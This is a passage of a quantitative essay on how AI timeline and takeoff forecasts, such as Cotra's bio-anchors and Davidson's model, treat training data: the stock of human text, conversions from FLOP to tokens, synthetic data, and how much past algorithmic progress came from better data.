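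A test can show that a program runs as intended, but not that the experiment it carries out was worth doing. Developers may therefore have plenty of data for programming and much less for choosing research questions. If data is also scarce for physical work, AI research could speed up early while AI remains unable to do the last few per cent of tasks for years. By Davidson's measure that would be a slow takeoff, even though AI improved very quickly in the meantime.

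### Whether AI can produce its own data

In another online exchange about the model, one participant expected training data and computation to slow progress once AI could do much of the thinking in research. The participant also suggested that progress might become harder around the level of AGI, where models would outgrow the data humans had produced.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI agreed that the model ignores possible data bottlenecks. The commenter wrote that a bottleneck would delay AGI, but that takeoff might be slower or faster depending on how developers solved it. The commenter did not expect much of a slowdown, because AI near the level of AGI should be able to produce its own training data. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove new results and learn from one another's proofs. A large population of AIs could also discuss problems, evaluate one another's work and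 learn from the results. Developers might also find algorithms that learn from less data, as the human brain seems to.

AIs could produce data by discussing problems among themselves much sooner for some tasks than for others. Mathematics is a favourable example because mathematicians can check a proof by reasoning alone. But a group of AIs could discuss a new drug for the equivalent of a thousand years and still need a clinical trial to find out whether it works.

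The argument also applies mainly to AI that is already close to AGI. Davidson's interval begins when AI can perform only 20% of tasks, and such AI may not be able to judge its own work on the other 80%. Developers would have to get data for those tasks from people, automatic checks or the real world until AI became good enough to supply it.

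## How much data the computation figures imply

Cotra and Davidson stated their training requirements in FLOP, but those totals imply a rough amount of data. The conversions into years and tokens below are illustrations based on the published medians and do not come from either forecast.

### From FLOP to years of experience

Cotra's central model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so dividing an anchor's median by 10¹⁶ gives the number of subjective seconds of experience the model would process during training.

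| Anchor | Median FLOP | Subjective seconds | Years | Share for each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 10³¹ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 35 hours |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 3×10¹⁷ | 9.5 billion | 14 months |
| Medium-horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 3×10¹⁸ | 95 billion | 12 years |
| Long-horizon | 10³⁸ | 10²² | 320 trillion | 40,000 years |

Cotra counts GPT-3's training text as 100 billion subjective seconds, so the short-horizon model would process 10,000 times as much. At three tokens a second, that is 3 quadrillion tokens. The true rate may be a little higher, since Epoch AI quotes Cotra as equating a subjective second with reading three to four words, which is four or five tokens.

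The long-horizon figure equals ten trillion lifetimes of 32 years. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so the model would need 100 times as much experience as all of them combined, even if each had lived 32 years.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because they come from dividing the medians of wide probability distributions, which is only approximate. Calculating the data directly from Cotra's central inputs gives 2×10¹⁶ subjective seconds for short horizons, which is twenty times the table's figure, but only twice the table's figure for long horizons. Epoch AI's summary gives different medians (10³² for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones), which would raise the first row tenfold and lower the last row tenfold.

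The division is even less reliable away from the median, because Cotra linked the model's size to its computation. A run with 63 times the median computation might therefore use a model ten times larger, trained on 6.3 times as much data. Dividing the run's total computation by 10¹⁶ would wrongly give 63 times as much data.

### A check against the Chinchilla rule

The Chinchilla result offers a second way to convert FLOP into tokens, with no assumptions about brains. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then:

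C = 6 × N × D

D = 20 × N

Replacing N with D/20 gives C = 0.3 × D², so D is the square root of C/0.3. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to project the size of future training sets. For Chinchilla's 5.8×10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the number DeepMind used.

| Training requirement | FLOP | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
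| Cotra's short-horizon median | 10³¹ | 3×10¹⁴ | 6×10¹⁵ |
| Davidson's 20% of tasks | 10³² | 9×10¹⁴ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Davidson's AGI | 10³⁶ | 9×10¹⁶ | 2×10¹⁸ |

In the first row, the rule gives the same number of parameters that Cotra derived from the brain, so the two methods also give similar amounts of data, 3 and 6 quadrillion tokens. The match is partly luck, given how rough the first method is.

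If developers use extra computation to increase a model's size and its training text by the same factor, data grows with the square root of computation. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute then implies a 100-fold gap in data.

If the harder tasks need longer horizons instead, the model stays the same size and all the extra computation goes into processing more experience, so the gap in data is also 10,000-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, AGI would need 10²⁰ subjective seconds, equivalent to 3×10²⁰ tokens. That is more than 100 times the table's figure of 2×10¹⁸, which is therefore a low estimate for anyone who expects long horizons to matter.

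### How much text people have written

In a 2024 revision of their study, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives 440 trillion tokens, and simulating the uncertainty in each one gave a median of 510 trillion. They then assumed that developers, after removing duplicates, could use 10% to 40% of this text without making the model much worse. They multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn more by going over the same text several times. The 300 trillion tokens are therefore "effective" tokens, and the number of different tokens is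 several times smaller.

Cotra's short-horizon median requires about 20 times this stock under the Chinchilla rule. Davidson's requirement is about 60 times the stock for 20% of tasks and about 6,000 times for AGI. Even if the stock is at the top of the interval, the short-horizon model needs six times as much.

One pass over 300 trillion tokens, with a model of the recommended size, takes about 3×10²⁸ FLOP. The computation for Cotra's short-horizon anchor would be enough for a run more than 300 times larger.

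Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would begin using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. They projected that training sets would grow about 2.4-fold a year at first, while the stock would grow by at most 10% a year. The date also depends on the model sizes developers choose. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The text runs out in 2027 if they use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and in 2025 if they use 100 times the recommended number.

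These dates deserve some caution, because the 2022 version of the study put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would run out of it by 2024. The estimate then rose about thirtyfold in two years, mostly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections, and that training on them more than once still improved models. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and one of Cotra's technical advisors on the 2020 report, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%.

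### How much text developers use

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 16 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

Most of these figures come from a dataset kept by Epoch AI, which finds that language models' training sets have grown 3.7-fold a year. The DeepSeek figure is from The Decoder, a technology news site, and DeepSeek itself gives "more than 32T". The largest disclosed training sets thus hardly grew between 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence of a shortage, since several leading companies don't disclose the size of theirs.

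Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. That would be half the stock. But the figure may have been inferred from the model's estimated computation, since it is close to what that computation implies for the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses on each token.

Developers have recently used much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. This took about 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the rule recommends just under 6 trillion tokens. Smaller models can be further from the rule. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters and 10.6 trillion training tokens, or nearly 900 tokens per parameter. Developers who continue this practice will need more data than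 the table of requirements implies, though they could choose larger models if text became scarce.

Trends in computation point to a similar date for running out of text. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Under the rule, a run of that size would use about 40 trillion tokens. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach 3×10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2028, two and a half years after Grok 4.

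### Getting more out of the same text

Repeated passes do little to close the gap, because the 300 trillion tokens already include them. The research that Villalobos and colleagues relied on found that repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by at most 3 to 15. They ruled out the upper part of that range because reaching it would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. Even a factor of 15 would raise the stock only to about a quadrillion tokens.

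Developers can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring as much improvement as using up to 100 times more computation, after which progress would level off. Starting from 3×10²⁸ FLOP, the full gain would be equivalent to training with about 3×10³⁰ FLOP. That is within a factor of four of Cotra's short-horizon median, and well within the uncertainty of both numbers, but about 30 times less than Davidson's requirement for 20% of tasks. The actual computation would be higher than the equivalent figure, because the method uses computation inefficiently to make up for missing text.

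Better algorithms could reduce the data requirement. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, partly because models learn more from the same data. If the savings were split between model size and data according to the Chinchilla rule, the data requirement would fall by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Counting from 2020, the requirement for Cotra's short-horizon anchor would fall to 300 trillion tokens in 2026, and Davidson's requirement for AGI would fall to that level around 2039.

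Nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from using less data, so those dates could be far off in either direction. Human learning is evidence that there is a lot of room for improvement, since the short-horizon model's 10¹⁵ subjective seconds are a million times what a person experiences by age 32.

### Private text, new text and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Adding an upper estimate for the public web brings the total to 3 quadrillion, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of the text from these platforms and apps. Training on private messages would seriously breach privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be of lower quality, and rival companies control different parts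 of it.

Paying people to write more would be slow. In one of the study's examples, 10 million people each type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. In a year they produce 70 trillion words, or almost 90 trillion tokens, and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They would need more than 60 years to write the 6 quadrillion tokens for Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Kokotajlo's argument that money can buy more data is much stronger for small amounts of specialised material than for general text.

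Counting each image and each second of video as 30 tokens, the study estimates that the world's online images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together, they would supply about a quarter of the 6 quadrillion.

Video adds less data when measured in subjective time than in tokens. At 30 tokens a second, 1,350 trillion tokens is 45 trillion seconds of footage, while the 300 trillion tokens of text would take 100 trillion seconds to read. Cotra's short-horizon model needs 1,000 trillion seconds. A second of video may teach a model more than a second of reading, particularly about how objects move, but neither tokens nor seconds measure that.

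Scientific instruments produce far larger quantities. One forecast cited in the study projected that genome sequencing alone would generate between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. It is unclear how much a model could learn from this data about anything other than genomes.

### Data that AI generates

AI systems can already produce more text than the forecasts require. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. An Epoch AI estimate, reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, suggests that by 2026 all the world's Blackwell chips (Nvidia's recent AI processors) could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. At that rate, they could generate 6 quadrillion tokens in less than four days and the 2×10¹⁸ tokens for Davidson's AGI in about three years, if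 they did nothing else.

The harder problem is to generate text that teaches a model something new. A 2024 review by Villalobos and colleagues found that generated data had worked best where a computer could check the results, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated data. Results for ordinary language were less consistent, partly because of the information loss Kannegieter warned about. Adding human text reduced this loss.

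Developers now select generated data carefully. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes training a model on 15.5 trillion tokens and then on a large synthetic collection of examples of AI agents at work, followed by practice in real and simulated environments. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of the web pages it used for V4. Both choices make sense because a developer can design and check the data it generates but has no such control over automatic text it finds online.

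Generating training data also takes computation that the forecasts' totals leave out. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If all the training data is generated by a model of the same size, total computation rises by a third. If developers keep only one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much computation as training. A forecast measured in FLOP could account for part of the data shortage by including this computation.

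### Which horizons depend on human text

The stock of text matters most for the short-horizon anchor, to which Cotra assigns 20% of her probability. The median data point in that range lasts 32 seconds, about as long as it takes to read a paragraph. Text also matters more to Cotra's 2022 views, because she then gave weight to a brain-sized language model with a one-second horizon. Such a model needs about 2 quadrillion tokens under her original scaling rule, nearly seven times the stock, and 6 quadrillion under Chinchilla's ratio.

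Text could supply only a small part of the training data for medium horizons. The median data point at those horizons lasts 8.8 hours, long enough for a person to read about 95,000 tokens, roughly a novel. All 300 trillion tokens would make about 3 billion data points of that length, while Cotra's formula gives a requirement of 650 trillion data points. Text is also a poor record of long tasks. A scientific paper that takes half an hour to read may describe a year of work and leave out most of the failed attempts. A model learning to do such work would need to make its own attempts and get feedback on them.

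Cotra imagined that the data for the long-horizon anchor would come from self-play, which has no fixed stock to exhaust, so the anchor doesn't depend on human text. Comparing its 10²² subjective seconds with the contents of the web therefore doesn't show whether developers could obtain that much data.

At the long-horizon median, self-play would have to provide 320 trillion years of experience, about 800 million times the 400,000 years of StarCraft that AlphaStar played. Producing that much in one calendar year would take about 35 billion copies of the model running at once, each at 9,000 times normal speed. The simulated worlds would also have to be rich enough to teach skills that are useful outside them.

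## Better data counted as algorithmic progress

Data also enters both forecasts through algorithmic progress, which multiplies the computation developers can buy. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Better training data also lowers that computation, so part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be due to improved data.

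Suppose the toy language model with 1,000 parameters reaches a certain test score after training on 10,000 tokens, which takes 20 million FLOP. One researcher finds a training method that lets the model learn twice as much from each token, so 5,000 tokens and 10 million FLOP are enough. Another keeps the old method but deletes the half of the text that is spam. Training on the remaining 5,000 tokens gives the same score and also takes 10 million FLOP, so both researchers have doubled efficiency.

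Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality, along with algorithms and training techniques, as a source of the gains that people often call algorithmic progress.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra and Davidson both assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the oldest, AlexNet. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 70% a year.

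Cotra chose a slower rate for TAI. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody can measure progress towards a transformative model that does not exist yet. Davidson followed her in this, although most of the measurements he knew of suggested that efficiency doubled every one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

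The image models all learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so Cotra's main evidence largely excluded improvements in data.

### The comparison with later figures

In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened since. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. This figure combines 3.6-fold growth in the computation of the largest training runs with a tripling of efficiency, a gain of about 200% a year instead of 30%. Astral Codex Ten gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold, but Crox puts the original model's figure at about 2.5-fold and estimates the actual growth at about 12-fold.

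The faster trends explain only part of the earlier date for AGI. On their own, they moved full automation in the model from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and therefore lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² effective FLOP. Together, the faster trends and the lower requirement moved the date to late 2028. The average over a range of scenarios was 2030.

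The comparison does not show that the faster gains came from better algorithms. Crox noted that the term could be split into algorithms and data, but decided that the update didn't need the split. Crox made efficiency triple each year by having research inputs in the model grow 2.4-fold a year, since each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. In the model, the whole gain therefore comes from researchers and their experiments, including whatever part actually came from buying or filtering data.

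Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap between the two rates to task difficulty, since matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and progress on harder tasks has been faster. Better data is another possible reason. Developers trained language models, unlike the six image models, on whatever text they had at the time, and that text kept improving.

### What the threefold figure measures

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of English text, the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law of this form:

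prediction error = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows every year, and effective data is defined the same way. From the growth of the two factors, Ho and colleagues calculated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold improvement each year. Even halving every 22 months is a little faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed.

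The formula separates data efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token, from parameter efficiency, but it does not isolate the effect of better data. Ho and colleagues attributed 56% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021 to larger models, 31% to more data, 11% to greater data efficiency and under 2% to greater parameter efficiency. A better training method and a spam filter both raise data efficiency, and Ho and colleagues wrote that they could not distinguish the two with their model.

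Anson Ho revisited the split in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and called it weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led to most of the gain being attributed to parameters instead. The 2024 study had also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

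Algorithmic progress can be fast for reasons other than better data. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a study of a hundred image-recognition models in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. According to Ho and colleagues, most of that gain came from more efficient use of computation rather than of data.

### Experiments with the data held fixed

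Ho and colleagues' rate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain in experiments. They trained small language models of older and newer designs on the same web text, so data could not explain any difference between them.

At small scale, all the changes they tested added up to a gain of only 7.9-fold over the LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, however. Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gave much bigger gains:

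| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Gains like these multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain. On that scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total.

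This leaves a factor of 6.5 between the total and 22,000, or about a fifth of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data selection could explain part of this gap, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations. Based on other studies, they estimate the gain from data at threefold or less, though the developers of one dataset claimed a tenfold gain from theirs.

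The remainder is too uncertain to estimate data's contribution. The largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two scaling trends by 25%, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A 45-fold gain would be left to explain at the low end of that range, and nothing at the high end.

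The Chinchilla row also shows that an algorithmic gain can raise the data requirement. Developers can get that 3.7-fold improvement only if they have the extra text it requires, but a forecast without a data term counts the gain whether or not they have the text.

### Old recipes on new data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should split AI progress into computation, algorithms and data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 with nearly the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributed the difference almost entirely to a larger training set aimed at the skills people test.

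Millidge said he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They used the recipes to train models on the different collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

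| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12-fold | 51% |
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 24% |
| Both | About 15-fold | 57% |

The text thus accounts for about two thirds of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. Multiplied together, the separate gains would be 44-fold, three times what Patel and Han got from changing both the text and the recipe, so the benefits of better text and better recipes overlap at least partly.

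The estimate of 24% a year for recipes is close to the 30% that Cotra and Davidson assumed, which suggests their figure was roughly right for algorithms in the narrow sense. But Patel and Han used runs tens of millions of times smaller than the largest known run, and they expected many improvements in recipes to matter more at scale. Much research on model design has gone into keeping very large runs from breaking down, which lets developers use more computation but doesn't reduce the computation a small run needs.

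Better text may also matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot when developers remove bad text. A large model needs so much text that, after strict filtering, it would have to train on the same material dozens of times. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an earlier set of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmark questions were mostly about topics common on web pages.

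*Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence from larger runs, in which Nvidia tested three web datasets on a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Each run took about 5×10²² FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest. The average score on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, a bigger difference than the paper's own change to the model's design produced. Data quality therefore still matters at that scale, though a difference in scores does not measure how much computation the better data saved.

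The same paper suggests that the best dataset did so well because its makers had rewritten web pages in varied words. In earlier experiments, a model could fail to answer a question about a fact after training on it a hundred times in the same wording, but succeed after training on it in several different forms. Developers can therefore improve a dataset without adding new facts.

Patel and Han's results seem to conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gain came from a change of design. Much of the difference may come from the periods they studied. Gundlach and colleagues' period starts in 2012, before the transformer existed, while Patel and Han's starts after developers had adopted it. The later period is more relevant to forecasts made in 2020 and 2023.

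### Differences between developers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. It divided the differences in their performance between computation, progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular developers and everything specific to a single model. Shared progress improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, but computation explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

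Mertens and colleagues do not give data its own category in this study. They calculate computation from the number of parameters and tokens, so a larger training set counts as scale. They count a developer's private high-quality data as part of that developer's advantage, while a public dataset that everyone adopts would count as shared progress. Microsoft had the largest advantage, using computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Better data could explain this, since Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of what better data can do, but the study cannot confirm it.

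Some of the apparent savings rely on computation already used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT. Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but a developer trying to build the first AGI has no stronger model to learn from, so forecasters should not count on this part of the gain.

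Ho concluded that better data probably accounted for most of the recent progress, though he admitted that the numbers did not fully add up. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast improvement. Ho's best guess for total progress was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. That figure includes the later stages of training, which most estimates miss.

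Data aimed at benchmarks also supports Cotra's reason for choosing a slower rate. If developers collect practice questions that resemble the tests, the computation needed to pass them falls quickly, but it may fall much less for work that nobody has turned into a test.

### If the gains from data stopped

Davidson now accepts that the problem affects his own forecasts. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he wrote that "a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains" could plausibly come from better data. If data becomes harder to improve, forecasts that extrapolate the past rate of gains will overestimate future progress.

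To see how much this could matter, suppose that computation grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 10.8-fold. (Astral Codex Ten's 10.7 reflects rounding.) Crossing Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 3.9 years. If half the efficiency gain, in logarithmic terms, came from data and that half stopped, efficiency would grow by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73, a year. Effective compute would then grow 3.6 × 1.73 = 6.2-fold a year, and crossing the gap would take 5.0 years.

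| Share of the efficiency gain from data | Growth per year after data stops improving | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8-fold | 3.9 |
| Half | 6.2-fold | 5.0 |
| Two thirds, as in Patel and Han's experiment | 5.2-fold | 5.6 |
| All | 3.6-fold | 7.2 |

The calculation assumes that data stops improving just as developers start to cross the gap, that they keep the gains they already have, and that algorithms and computation continue at the same pace. It also leaves out help from AI, which shortens the crossing in Davidson's simulation. If data improved half as fast as before, the second row would show 4.4 years instead of 5.0.

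Crox's update brings the forecast date for AGI closer, but its faster rate of algorithmic progress also makes that date more sensitive to data, which the model does not include. If efficiency grew at the original 30% a year and computation still grew 3.6-fold, losing half the efficiency gain would delay the crossing by about half a year. At the newer rate, the delay would be more than a year.

### Algorithms that need less data

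Davidson's essay describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. If algorithms reduce the data requirement as they reduce computation, a model that tracks only software and computation already accounts for part of the solution to a data shortage.

Whether it does depends on the type of improvement. In the toy example, three different changes each double efficiency:

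| Change | Training computation | Text the developer must collect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million FLOP | 10,000 tokens |
| A method that learns twice as much per token | 10 million FLOP | 5,000 tokens |
| A filter that removes spam | 10 million FLOP | 10,000 tokens |
| A design that needs half the parameters | 10 million FLOP | 10,000 tokens |

Davidson's model would count all three as the same gain in software. Only the first helps a developer who has 5,000 tokens and cannot get more. The filter also works only once, because it leaves no spam to remove.

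If Ho and colleagues' split between data and parameters were reliable, and if the data had not improved, the split would suggest that much of the past gain came from models needing less data. Davidson considers it unclear how much less data language models now need to learn the same things. Whatever the reduction, developers kept enlarging their training sets while algorithmic efficiency, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improved two- to sixfold a year.

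Because of this overlap, adding a data term to these models can count the same improvements twice. If the new term includes improvements in data quality, the forecaster has to remove them from the software term. Leaving the data term out avoids the double counting, but then the software term has to stand in for every kind of data. It does that best where some data already exists and a better method can get more out of it. If a developer has no surgical recordings, for example, a method that halves the number a model needs will not help.

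## How later forecasting models treat data

Four forecasting models from 2025 build on Cotra's and Davidson's work or address the same questions. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models how AI might transform the world economy. Two more accompany AI 2027, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI could take over the coding at an AI company, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how fast AI would improve after that. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced both with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

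None of the four has a variable for the supply of data, but they leave it out in different ways:

| Model | What determines AI's abilities | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Effective compute | Left out, and listed as a limitation |
| *Timelines Forecast* | The trend in how long a task AI can complete | No term |
| *Takeoff Forecast* | Software progress on a fixed supply of computation | Counted as part of software |
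| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Effective compute, converted into task length | Assumed to improve in proportion to algorithms |

### Effective compute without data

In GATE, as in Davidson's model, effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can perform. Erdil and colleagues also count the computation a model uses while it works:

capability = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, and ι is how many times more computation the model can use on a task than it normally would. The parameter m, which is estimated to be between 1 and 2, is how many orders of magnitude of this extra computation replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If C is 10³⁰ FLOP, ι is 100 and m is 2, the model can do what would otherwise take a training run of 10³¹ FLOP.

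Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner can't spend anything on data. The limits on computation are much more detailed and include bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and the heat computers give off.

Erdil and colleagues justify this by arguing that "few factors rival compute" as a predictor of AI progress, once forecasters adjust for better software. Their main evidence is scaling laws, but these show only what more compute achieves when data grows with it.

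The omission was deliberate. Three of GATE's main contributors had also worked on the study by Villalobos and colleagues of when developers will run out of text, which GATE cites as a reason for concern. Erdil and colleagues warn that leaving out data could make GATE's dates for automation too early, especially for tasks that AI must learn through a robot body or physical experiments.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that a later version of the model could treat data as a complement to computation, so that extra computation would not fully make up for missing data. Davidson's idea of a FLOP-data gap is more optimistic, because developers could cross the gap with more computation or more data. Erdil and colleagues expect a data term to complicate the model, since it would have to cover data requirements, the cost of collecting data and the effect on automation. They think the term would be most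 useful for the period before AI reaches human level.

### Trends that already include data

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends a trend rather than estimating a training requirement. The trend comes from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks and finds the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025, a leading model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months.

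The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which does the work of a company's best engineer 30 times faster and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland guessed that this would require completing METR-style tasks that take a person ten working years, though his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16 doublings of task length, or six years at a steady pace. The model's original median was earlier, in 2027, because the doublings could speed up and AI could help with the research.

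METR's trend reflects all the text, demonstrations and environments that developers added over the period it covers. Extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding suitable data at a similar rate, even when the tasks last for months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 10% chance that the doublings would slow down, and suggested that this might happen if each longer task length required a lot of training on tasks of that length. This is close to Cotra's reason for giving weight to long horizons.

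Their second method starts from a test of AI research skills and adds time for each ability the test does not cover. One such ability is working with very large codebases, for which Lifland and Jurkovic each allowed three months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 11 months, partly because developers might need synthetic data, which could be very hard to generate for such complex software.

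A post on the forum LessWrong, *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, criticises the forecast for not considering whether enough data exists to train a model to reason reliably over months-long projects. It argues that a shortage could delay AGI by years or decades.

The disagreement depends on how much practice AI needs at each project length. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that the doublings would get faster even without AI's help, partly because a person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one. If AI is similar, developers may need few long examples. But they also noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do, so it may not generalise from short projects to long ones as easily.

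Epoch AI's *AI 2030* also extrapolates, but from the growth of training runs. It acknowledges that data for the largest runs may be hard to find, but assumes that synthetic data and other media, such as images and video, will be enough.

### Data as part of software

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI progress into hardware and software, and defined software as "the algorithms and data used to convert compute into more capable AIs". For each stage of takeoff, they estimated how long people alone would need to make the software improvements, then reduced that time to account for AI's help.

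This let them put a time on some data problems. To get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, they considered four cases:

| What developers need | Probability | Median time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the coder is already good enough | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments | 25% | 2 years |
| New environments that also take much more computation | 30% | 5 years |
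| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | 5 years |

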